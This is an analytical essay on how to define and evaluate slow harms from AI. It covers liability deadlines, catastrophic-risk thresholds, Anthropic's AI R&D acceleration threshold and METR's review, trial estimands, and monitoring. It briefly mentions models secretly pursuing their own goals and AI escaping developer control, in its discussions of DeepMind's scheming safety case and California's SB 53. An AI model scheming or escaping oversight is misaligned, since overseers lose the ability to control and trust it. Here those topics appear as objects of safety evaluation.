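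Lawmakers often add a final deadline for claims that applies regardless of what the victim knew. Manufacturers and insurers want one because witnesses forget, records disappear, and nobody can set a sensible price for a product that may lead to claims fifty years later.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive combines a discovery rule with final cut-offs. It covers products, including software and AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The table shows how it would apply to the student, assuming her AI companion went on the market in January 2027.

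| Rule | Time allowed | The student's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation period | 3 years from when she knew, or should have known, of the injury, the defect and who was liable | January 2035, if she first learned of the defect from the trial |
| Ordinary cut-off | 10 years after the product went on the market | January 2037 |
| Cut-off for latent personal injury | 25 years after the product went on the market | January 2052 |

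The longer cut-off is for people who could not sue within ten years because their injury was slow to emerge. The previous directive ended everyone's right to claim after ten years. But an injury can appear promptly while the evidence about its cause arrives late. If the trial's results had been published in 2038 instead of 2032, the student would have been ill for eight years without good reason to blame the companion. The company could argue that her depression was never latent and that her right to claim ended in 2037. Because long studies of AI are rare, late evidence may be a more common problem than late injury.

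If a company substantially modifies a product, the cut-off for the modified version runs from the date that version became available. A companion whose maker replaces the underlying model every year could therefore have several cut-off dates, and the student might have to show which version made her ill.

The directive covers psychological damage only if it is "medically recognised". The student's depression qualifies, but her loneliness in 2028 probably does not. This rule is close to the bad-state account of harm, because a court needs a diagnosis, not just evidence that she used to be happier. Requiring a diagnosis makes claims easier to check, but it excludes people who lost friends and confidence without becoming ill.

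She would also have to prove that a defect in the companion caused her depression. A court may presume this link if technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. She might not qualify for that presumption, because the chance that the companion caused her depression is only one in three. If 25 users in every 100 became depressed instead of 15, the chance would be 15 in 25, or 60%, and her case would be much stronger. A product can therefore cause many illnesses without any one victim being able to show that it probably caused theirs.

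### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The company may also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Supporters say that nobody can guard against an unknowable danger, and that without this defence companies would hesitate to sell new medicines or other useful products. Critics reply that the injured person could not have known either, and is usually less able than the company to bear the cost. The directive lets countries exclude the defence in some circumstances, so the student's chances may depend on where she lives.

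The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company can't rely on having failed to read the research. For software, the test also covers the period after launch when the product is still under the manufacturer's control. A company that was still updating the companion when the trial's results were published would find it harder to use the defence than one that sold a finished product in 2027 and never updated it. But if no one follows users for five years, no one can discover a defect that takes that long to show, so the defence protects companies best where little research has been done.

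### The social media cases

In 2026, American courts had to judge a cumulative psychological injury in lawsuits that accused social media companies of designing addictive products. In the first case to reach a jury in Los Angeles, a twenty-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. testified that she had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said that features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications had made her use the apps compulsively, and that this had damaged her mental health. Her lawyers focused on design partly because US law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Focusing on design also meant that they did not have to identify one harmful post among years of scrolling.

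Lawyers for Meta, which owns Instagram, argued that her problems came from a difficult home life. But California law does not require a product to be the only cause of an injury. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and in March 2026 it found that the negligence was. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. The companies disputed the verdict.

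A substantial-factor test suits slow harm better than CSET's requirement, because it can cover a product that made an existing problem considerably worse. It also relies heavily on judgment. Jurors heard one person's history and could not compare it with how she would have fared without an account, so another jury could have heard the same evidence and blamed her home life. The verdict does not show how social media affects the average teenager.

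The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case the state brought under its consumer protection law. The jury counted violations of the law, such as misleading statements about children's safety, rather than injuries to particular children. A state that sues this way doesn't have to wait for an illness or prove what caused it. The penalty is for a process harm, so it doesn't measure how badly anyone suffered.

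### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

Compensation makes little sense for a disaster that kills the people who would have claimed it. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, therefore requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

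- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

The numbers are clear enough for a court to apply, but the words "single incident" exclude almost every slow harm. If an AI companion contributed to ten suicides a year for ten years, 100 people would have died without any incident reaching the threshold. Lawmakers had a reason for this limit, since a law on catastrophes would lose its focus if it also covered every product that does gradual damage on a large scale. Still, anyone who takes "no catastrophic risk" to mean "safe" will be misled.

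Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing severe risks, uses "catastrophic risk" differently from California's SB 53. In the policy, the term means the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, with no figures given. The company deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents. An accident that killed 60 people could therefore be a catastrophe under the California law but fall well short of one under the policy.

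Google DeepMind has chosen not to set an exact threshold for severe harm. It describes such harm as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and holds that society, not the company, should decide whether a given harm is severe. This position has some merit, because people outside the company have much more right than the company does to decide how many deaths count as severe.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers object that outsiders cannot check this claim because DeepMind does not say what scale of harm it covers. They argue that until society agrees on a definition of severe harm, the company has to state the one it is using. For their review, they adopted their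 own threshold of a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

Even with a number in hand, the reviewers do not apply it consistently. To show that severe harm doesn't require great cunning, they cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty software. That is less than half their own financial threshold. (Their other example, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, clears it easily, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone.)

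### Capability as an early measure

Companies cannot release a model just to find out whether it causes a catastrophe, so they test what it is able to do and decide in advance which abilities call for stronger protection. These capability thresholds serve as early measures of harms that nobody has yet seen. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons.

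Nobody can validate this early measure in the usual way. Economists could compare the forecasts of a job-training index with nine years of employment records, but there are no records of past AI catastrophes to show how often a given ability leads to one. A capable model may do no harm because its safeguards work, or because nobody tries to misuse it. Crossing a threshold is therefore a reason to take precautions, not evidence that the deployment has failed.

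The tests also become less useful as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI that does AI research, and that the decision required more subjective judgment than it would like. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. One response is to act whenever a dangerous ability can't be ruled out. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out dangerous cyberattack abilities.

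### Two years of progress in one

The research threshold exists because faster AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner than expected. Under Anthropic's policy, one of the company's models would meet the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of progress would also meet it. This requires that the company "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

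"Twice the rate" means two years of ordinary progress in one year. In the policy's example, models normally gain a factor of 3 in computing power and a factor of 3 in efficiency each year, or 9 in total. At double the rate, they gain 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. The first wording could also have meant twice the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic removed the ambiguity in April 2026. Staff who used its strongest internal model later estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If those estimates are even roughly right, the company would easily have met the productivity version.

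The table shows how the company's position changed over three months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions of the company's S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the unpublished version of the company's August risk report.

| 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
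|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | Progress has sped up, "by less than a factor of 2" |
| August | Risk report, private version | Best estimate just below 2, though more than 2 is plausible |
| 26 October | S-1 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This has already happened in the past; it may "imminently meet" the threshold |
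| 9 November | Report on its new model, Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall pace. The second amendment states that Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

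### METR's objections

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had been disputing the company's account for months. In May, METR (2026) criticised the February risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself. The August report did consider this, and METR was able to read the private version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was literally true of that figure, but the difference of 0.03 amounts to about 11 days of ordinary progress in a year. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly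 two" would have been more informative. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although the multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the assessment's finding that scores on a combined set of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes 2, the benchmarks alone cannot show whether the company had crossed its threshold.

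Several objections point to a lower figure. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes METR's own caution that the acceleration may be limited to tasks a computer can grade. 80,000 Hours also reports a reply to Ord from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Outsiders can hardly check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

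The choice of comparison matters here too. METR's best guess, as reported by 80,000 Hours, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If ordinary progress is 1 unit a year and current progress is 2, AI has added 0.8 and other causes 0.2, so the company would now be progressing at 1.2 without AI. On this rough calculation, progress is twice as fast as in the past but only about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would be now without AI. The policy's later wording, as Zinner describes it, uses both comparisons. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the assessment and the policy together and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

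### Forecasts or observed effects?

The main argument for acting on forecasts is that the evidence arrives late. Benchmarks measure models that already exist, so by the time scores show faster progress, researchers have finished the work that produced it. If the pace has doubled, a company that waits six months to be sure has waited through what used to be a year of progress. Protections also take time to build. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This system would be of little use if work on it started only after such behaviour had occurred.

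A false alarm may also do little damage, because better logs and stronger security would be worth having even if progress slowed down. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has gone further and postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on choices developers make beforehand, a view that is hard to reconcile with waiting for observed harm.

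People who want definitions based on observed effects can point out that this threshold is far from any injury. The company expects faster progress, which may produce more capable models, which may contribute to a catastrophe. Any of these steps might not happen. METR judged the risk from the July models to be low even though it thought they might have crossed the threshold. A government that restricted research because of such a prediction could delay useful medicines to prevent a danger that would never have come, and nobody could show afterwards that the restriction had been unnecessary.

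Forecasts are also hard to check, and the forecaster may have something to gain. A company about to sell shares might benefit from telling investors that its progress is speeding up, or it might play down a danger that could bring regulation. Outsiders can't rule out either motive without seeing the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the details would show rivals how to go faster. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it means the public has to take the forecast on trust.

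Relying on forecasts is easier to justify when a precaution imposes little burden and is easy to reverse. When it heavily burdens people who had no say in it, there is a stronger case for relying on observed effects. In both cases, a forecast is more useful if later events could show it to be wrong. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, what acceleration it expects from them, or by when.

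## How can a definition be fixed in advance and still be corrected?

People who define failure after seeing the results can choose a definition that suits them, just as a company that forecasts faster progress without naming a model or a date can later find a reading of the forecast that came true. If a school waits for the exam results before defining failure, the vendor can point to the homework marks and a critic to the weakest pupils. Writing the definition down at the start prevents this, but the school may then be stuck with one that measures the wrong thing. Cancer doctors agreed on a rule for failure after radiotherapy in 1996 and had to replace it nine years later.

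### Writing the outcome down first

Suppose an AI tutor has no effect, and a researcher measures ten unrelated outcomes. At the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A researcher who chooses the outcome afterwards can report only the significant one, perhaps in good faith. Pre-specification prevents this by fixing the outcome, comparator, follow-up window and analysis in writing before anyone sees results.

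Medicine has public registers for this purpose. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether researchers keep to them. For every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, the team compared the report with the plan made before the trial. All five journals endorse a guideline that lets researchers change outcomes if they declare and explain the change, so the team counted declared changes as correct. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies. The trials correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new.

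The 87% makes the problem sound worse than it is, because a trial was counted even if it left out only one secondary outcome out of a dozen. But 13 trials left out at least one primary outcome, which is much harder to excuse.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. A public plan therefore does little unless somebody compares it with the results and has the power to correct the record. Checking is also slow, taking one to seven hours per trial. The team added two outcomes to its own study at the end and declared both, which is all the guideline requires.

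### When people stop using the system

A plan to "compare exam marks after a year" doesn't specify how to handle a pupil who gives up the tutor in January. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which agrees common rules for drug trials, addressed this problem in its E9(R1) guideline, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). ICH asks researchers to define an estimand, a precise description of the effect they want to estimate. It covers the people, the treatments compared, the outcome, how to summarise the outcome across people, and how to handle "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment starts that change what an outcome means or prevent it from existing, such as stopping treatment or dying.

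ICH separates stopping the treatment from leaving the study. A pupil who stops using the tutor can still sit the exam, and the researcher has to decide how to count that mark, but if a pupil moves abroad, there is no mark and the researcher has to deal with missing data.

Suppose 40 of the 200 pupils in the invented school stop using the tutor in January and join the homework club. They average 62 in the summer exam, while the 160 who keep the tutor average 52, so the overall average is 54. Pupils at the comparison school average 58. The guideline describes five strategies, each for answering a different question.

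| Strategy | Question | With tutor | With club | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How do pupils do if the school offers the tutor, whether or not they keep using it? | 54 | 58 | −4 |
| Hypothetical | How would they have done if nobody had stopped? | 53 | 58 | −5 |
| Composite | How do they do if stopping counts as a mark of zero? | 41.6 | 58 | −16.4 |
| While on treatment | How were they doing when they last used it? | 51 | 58 | −7 |
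| Principal stratum | What is the effect on pupils who would keep using it? | 52 | 57 | −5 |

The hypothetical row depends on a guess that the 40 would have averaged 57 if they had kept the tutor, and the last row depends on a guess that pupils similar to the 160 averaged 57 with the club. Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024) point out in *The estimands framework* that no trial can check such assumptions with its own data. The other three strategies need few assumptions if no marks are missing.

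They can still mislead. The "while on treatment" row uses the 40 pupils' January test, in which they averaged 47, so it compares some January marks with summer ones. Kahan and colleagues advise against the composite strategy when only one group can experience the event, and here only pupils with a tutor can abandon it. Dropping the 40 and comparing the other 160 with everyone at the club gives −6, which exaggerates the damage because the pupils who left were stronger. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* warns against this kind of exclusion.

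For an evaluator looking for harm, the treatment-policy figure is the safest to estimate but can be too reassuring. If every pupil stopped using a very bad tutor within a month, the exam results would show almost no effect. ICH warns of a similar problem in trials meant to show that one treatment is no worse than another, because the groups can become more alike after people stop or switch. It recommends also reporting results such as the share of people in each group who used another treatment. The head teacher would learn much more from seeing −4 together with "one in five gave up" than from −4 alone.

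### Judges who do not know who had the AI

Someone still has to decide whether a particular case meets the definition. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week trial of the AI tutor Medly in which an AI marked the final test and the class teacher checked the marks and could change them. A teacher who knows which pupils used the tutor may unintentionally mark them more generously.

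Drug trials often give this job to a blinded committee of independent experts, who classify each event from records that do not reveal the treatment. This takes time and money, and the committee can classify only the events it receives. In RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, doctors and patients knew who was taking the drug. An FDA reviewer suspected that this had affected which heart problems were sent to the committee. In 2010 the agency ordered an independent review of the records. The second review broadly confirmed the first, but settling the question took nearly three years.

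Evaluators of AI face an extra difficulty because the style of a chatbot's reply can reveal its source. They can reduce this by giving the judges a short summary of the facts and advice instead of the original wording.

### Changing a definition in the open

If people disagree about the right definition, researchers can report the results under several. The Latvian tuberculosis study did this and showed how much the cure rate depended on the definition. Applying more definitions takes little extra work once the data exist. But each side may then quote the figure it likes, so the researchers need to name in advance the one definition on which the decision will be based.

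When a definition turns out to be wrong, evaluators can apply the new one to old cases if they have kept the raw records. Cancer researchers could test and replace their 1996 rule because hospitals had kept every blood-test reading. A school that stores only "pass" or "fail" cannot re-score old exams if it later decides that the pass mark was too low. But keeping raw records means storing sensitive data for years. Re-scoring also brings back the danger that fixing the definition in advance was meant to prevent, since someone who has seen the results can propose the definition that improves them.

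The ICH guideline requires a formal protocol amendment to change a trial's estimand (GMP Compliance, *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*). The Covid-19 pandemic gave many researchers a legitimate reason to make such a change. *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) works through a neuroscience example with five ordinary kinds of intercurrent event and two caused by the pandemic. It shows how to ask what a drug would have done without lockdowns and the withdrawals they caused. A change like this is easier to trust because its cause lies outside the trial and has a public date.

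### Finding out that something is wrong

A definition can be corrected only if someone notices a problem, and four arrangements make this more likely.

**Provisional approval** forces a review on a fixed date. The EU's conditional authorisation for medicines, for example, lasts one year unless renewed. This makes planning harder for the company, and patients could lose a drug they rely on. The review can also become a formality, as happened with some of the FDA's accelerated approvals for cancer drugs. That is harder to do if permission lapses unless someone renews it.

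**A long-running comparison group** goes without the system, or keeps the old one, for years. The music service Pandora ran an experiment of this kind on advertising for 21 months. Sigerson and colleagues report that researchers who tried to recover its result with statistical methods that did not use the random assignment were often wrong, and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

Risk scores need such a group for another reason. If treatment keeps high-scoring patients well, a developer who updates the score with their records will end up rating such patients as low-risk, and doctors may stop treating them. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggests calculating no score for a random set of patients, so that the developer can see what happens without it. Some of those patients may miss a treatment they needed. *Designing a quasi-experiment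 to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) explores a design that builds on comparing patients just above the treatment cut-off with patients just below it. No one misses treatment because of random assignment, but the result applies only to patients near the cut-off.

**A registry** records everyone who receives a treatment and what happens to them. Australia's joint registry found that patients with one type of metal hip needed repeat surgery unusually often, and the manufacturer recalled the hip worldwide in 2010. Registries are expensive to maintain, and they lose much of their value if hospitals leave out cases. A list of complaints is a poor substitute because it does not show how many people used the product without trouble. The FDA's public database of adverse events has the same limitation, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*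 finds that its entries on AI devices are often missing, vague or inaccurate, and that they lack information about the data behind the models.

**A stopping rule** ties an early warning to an action. The Swedish breast-screening trial had one in case AI-supported reading found too few cancers. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose a general form for AI that makes predictions. The hospital chooses the largest fall in performance it will accept, written τ, and raises the alarm when the data show that

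performance at launch − performance now > τ

If a system was 90% accurate at launch and τ is 5 points, the alarm means that accuracy is below 85% and that chance is an unlikely explanation. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. With a 5% risk at each check, twelve independent monthly checks could give a false alarm in up to 46% of years, unless the hospital uses a method designed for repeated tests. Dolin and colleagues also stress that the correct answers often arrive late. If a system predicts illness three years ahead, a hospital that waits to see which patients become ill will get its warning three years late.

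### Where the 9% comes from

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after deployment. It cites Dolin and colleagues, who took the figure from a review published in October 2024. The reviewers read public FDA documents on 692 devices authorised up to 2023 and found a prospective post-launch surveillance study for 62 of them.

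The figure is therefore older than a 2026 citation suggests. It also describes only public documents, which may leave out some companies' plans. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) adds that the FDA has monitoring arrangements the public cannot see. In their own count, which runs to December 2025, the researchers could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main outcome was something like death, serious illness or quality of life. They may have missed some trials because they relied heavily on trial links in FDA summaries.

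### The model that is gone before the results arrive

Anyone who uses an AI product for three years will probably use several models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) searched the medical literature from January 2023 to June 2026 for *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial was published. Of the trials that named a model, 62% tested a family its developer had stopped updating, and half did not specify the version.

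Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials, because trials of model families still under development were no further behind than other studies. This evidence is weak because it covers only 22 trials and the main measure seems to count each study as using a recent release of its model family. A slow trial that used an early version of GPT-4 could look up to date. Their advice to design trials so that the model can be replaced is still useful.

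Researchers have to decide what they are following.

| What they follow | What they can conclude | What they cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Whether people offered the AI end up better or worse off, whatever they used later | Which product or version made the difference |
| The product | Whether the service does harm as its vendor runs it, updates included | Whether the current version is safer than the last |
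| The model version | What that version did while people used it | Its effects over a period longer than its life, unless someone keeps it running |

For slow harms, the best main analysis is usually to follow users across model updates. A pupil who leaves school unable to solve a problem has been harmed whichever version was responsible. In E9(R1)'s terms, this is a treatment-policy strategy, with updates as part of the treatment. It suits AI because vendors change models without warning. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025) reports that some statisticians think this strategy can cover events that nobody foresaw, whereas the other strategies require researchers to name the events explicitly.

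If each year's new users have their own comparison group, researchers can also estimate how much harm each version does. Suppose the first year's pupils use version 1 for six months and version 2 for six, and end up 4 marks behind their comparison group. The next year's pupils use version 2 throughout and end up 1 mark behind. If the damage builds up evenly, six months of version 2 accounts for half a mark of the first group's deficit and six months of version 1 for the other 3.5, so a full year of version 1 would have put them 7 marks behind. This estimate would be wrong if most of the damage happens in the first few weeks, or if damage from version 1 makes pupils more vulnerable to version 2. It also requires a record of who used which version and when.

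Another option is to repeat short trials. In the Medly trial, 929 pupils took the first test and 644 the last. Those with the tutor scored 13.95 out of 35, compared with 11.39 for those who revised in their own way. Harrison and colleagues call the result provisional, partly because 31% of the pupils dropped out, and they want schools to repeat such trials as the product changes. This would keep the evidence current, but repeating four-week trials cannot show what happens to pupils after a year.

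They also point out that some parts of a product change more slowly than others. The model may change every few months while features such as hints and feedback stay the same, and the teaching aim may last longer still. Old evidence is more likely to apply to a new version if a lasting feature caused the harm. If pupils learned less because the tutor gave complete answers, a newer model that also gives them will probably have the same fault.

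Old trials can also reduce the work of testing a new version. If a new version of a medical AI recommends the same care as the old one for 700 of the 1,000 patients in an earlier trial, researchers already know how those patients fared and need new data mainly on the other 300. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) develops a trial design that reuses earlier data. The design depends on old patients still being comparable with new ones, and they may not be if hospitals have changed their scanners or treatments.

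Regulators can ask developers to describe future updates in advance. The FDA's document for this is called a predetermined change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only a minority of the devices authorised in 2024 had a documented one. Whatever the design, the conclusion has to match the evidence. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that an old study can remain a reliable record of an old system. It becomes misleading when people quote it as a finding about what AI can do now.

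### Who should write the definition?

The developer knows the product best, holds the data and can write a definition before launch, but it also has an interest in launching. Williams and Scurrell argue that companies under pressure to launch are most likely to put off dealing with slow harms, which are hard to trace back to a product. They add that in-house testers are mostly technical adults, who look for the failures they can imagine and may overlook how a child or a confused older person would use the system.

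A regulator can impose the same definition on every company and demand the data. But it may act slowly or grow too close to the industry, and Williams and Scurrell concede that outside audits can become a routine that produces documents without improving safety. A regulator may also fail to enforce its definition, just as the medical journals in COMPare endorsed a rule on outcomes and then often declined to enforce it.

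Users know what they wanted from the product and what went wrong. But those who gave up on it or were seriously harmed are the least likely to answer a survey, and years of use may have changed what the others want.

The people an AI system affects may never use it, such as a patient whose scan it reads or a person whose friend now talks to a chatbot instead. They have a strong claim to a say in how harm is defined because they bear the harm without having chosen the risk. But they can be hard to find, they disagree with one another, and two or three representatives cannot speak for all of them.

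Several groups should share the work of defining harm and applying the definition. Kahan and colleagues recommend that clinicians, statisticians and patient representatives choose an estimand together. For AI, it would be reasonable for the people at risk to decide which harms count and how much harm is tolerable, while developers and statisticians advise on what researchers can measure. A body independent of the vendor should keep the dated document and apply it. This is slower than leaving the work to the vendor, and whoever pays that body may still influence it.

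### A protocol for a benefits chatbot

Suppose a city council launches a chatbot in January 2027 that tells residents which state benefits they can claim and helps with the forms. Until then, residents had to wait for a human adviser. That year, 16,000 people who ask for help agree to join a study. A computer randomly offers the chatbot to half of them and an adviser to the other half, who are the comparison group. Anyone in the chatbot group can still ask for an adviser.

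| Time | Outcome | The chatbot passes if |
|---|---|---|
| One month, then every month | Dangerous errors in 400 random chatbot conversations | There are fewer than 12 |
| One year after each person asked | Share of entitled people who receive the benefit, in a sample of 2,000 per group | The 95% interval rules out a shortfall of 5 percentage points or more |
| Three years after each person asked | Share with a serious harm, meaning a demand to repay over £500 or an eviction for rent arrears | The 95% interval rules out an increase of 1 percentage point or more |

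A dangerous error is advice that could cost someone a benefit or leave them in debt. The council counts these errors as an early measure, which it uses only to decide whether to pause the chatbot. If 1% of conversations contain such an error, the chance of finding 12 or more in a month is about one in 1,000, so false alarms will be rare. If the true rate is 5%, the count will reach 12 in the first month about 98% of the time.

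The last follow-up window is three years because officials may review a claim long after paying it and then ask for the money back. A panel of people who have claimed benefits chose the £500 and the limit of one percentage point. They had to face the fact that the chatbot could pass with almost 80 extra serious harms among 8,000 people. A stricter limit would have needed a much larger study. If advisers' clients have a 60% chance of receiving their benefit and a 4% chance of serious harm, a chatbot exactly as good as the advisers has about a 90% chance of passing each of the two later tests.

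Two welfare advisers check the monthly conversations. A former tribunal judge, a debt adviser and a past claimant classify the later cases from files that don't show who gave the advice. They don't have to decide whether the advice caused an eviction, because the random assignment lets the council compare the groups' totals.

The main analysis counts everyone in the group the computer assigned them to, even if they stopped using the chatbot, also saw an adviser or asked a different AI at home. The council reports how many did each. Model updates count as part of the service, and the vendor must log the date of every one. If someone dies, the judges count harms up to that point, and the council reports deaths separately. If someone moves away and cannot be traced, the council treats their data as missing and shows how the result would change if such people had fared well or badly.

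The vendor's licence ends in March 2029 unless the council renews it after seeing the one-year results. A renewed licence ends in March 2031, when the three-year results are due. The protocol also has a rule for changing the definition:

- Anyone can propose a change in writing, with a date and a reason.
- The claimants' panel and an independent statistician decide on it without seeing the results for the two groups.
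- The council keeps the original files, applies the new definition to all of them, and publishes the results under both definitions.
- A change can add a harm but cannot erase a failure under the old definition. If the council thinks the old definition was unfair to the vendor, it can renew the licence anyway and publish its reasons.

In October 2028, a charity reports that some residents who followed correct advice to claim a new benefit permanently lost an older one that paid more. Nobody had foreseen this. The residents had no debt and had not been evicted, and the one-year test counted them as successes because they were receiving a benefit they were entitled to. The panel adds a lasting loss of more than £500 a year to the list of serious harms.

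| Definition of serious harm | Chatbot | Advisers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 4.0% | +0.1 points (−0.5 to 0.7) |
| Revised | 6.5% | 4.9% | +1.6 points (0.9 to 2.3) |

The chatbot passes under the original definition and fails under the revised one. The vendor keeps the payments it earned under the original contract, since it could not have known about the new test when it signed. The council does not renew the licence until the chatbot sends anyone who might lose an older benefit to a human adviser.
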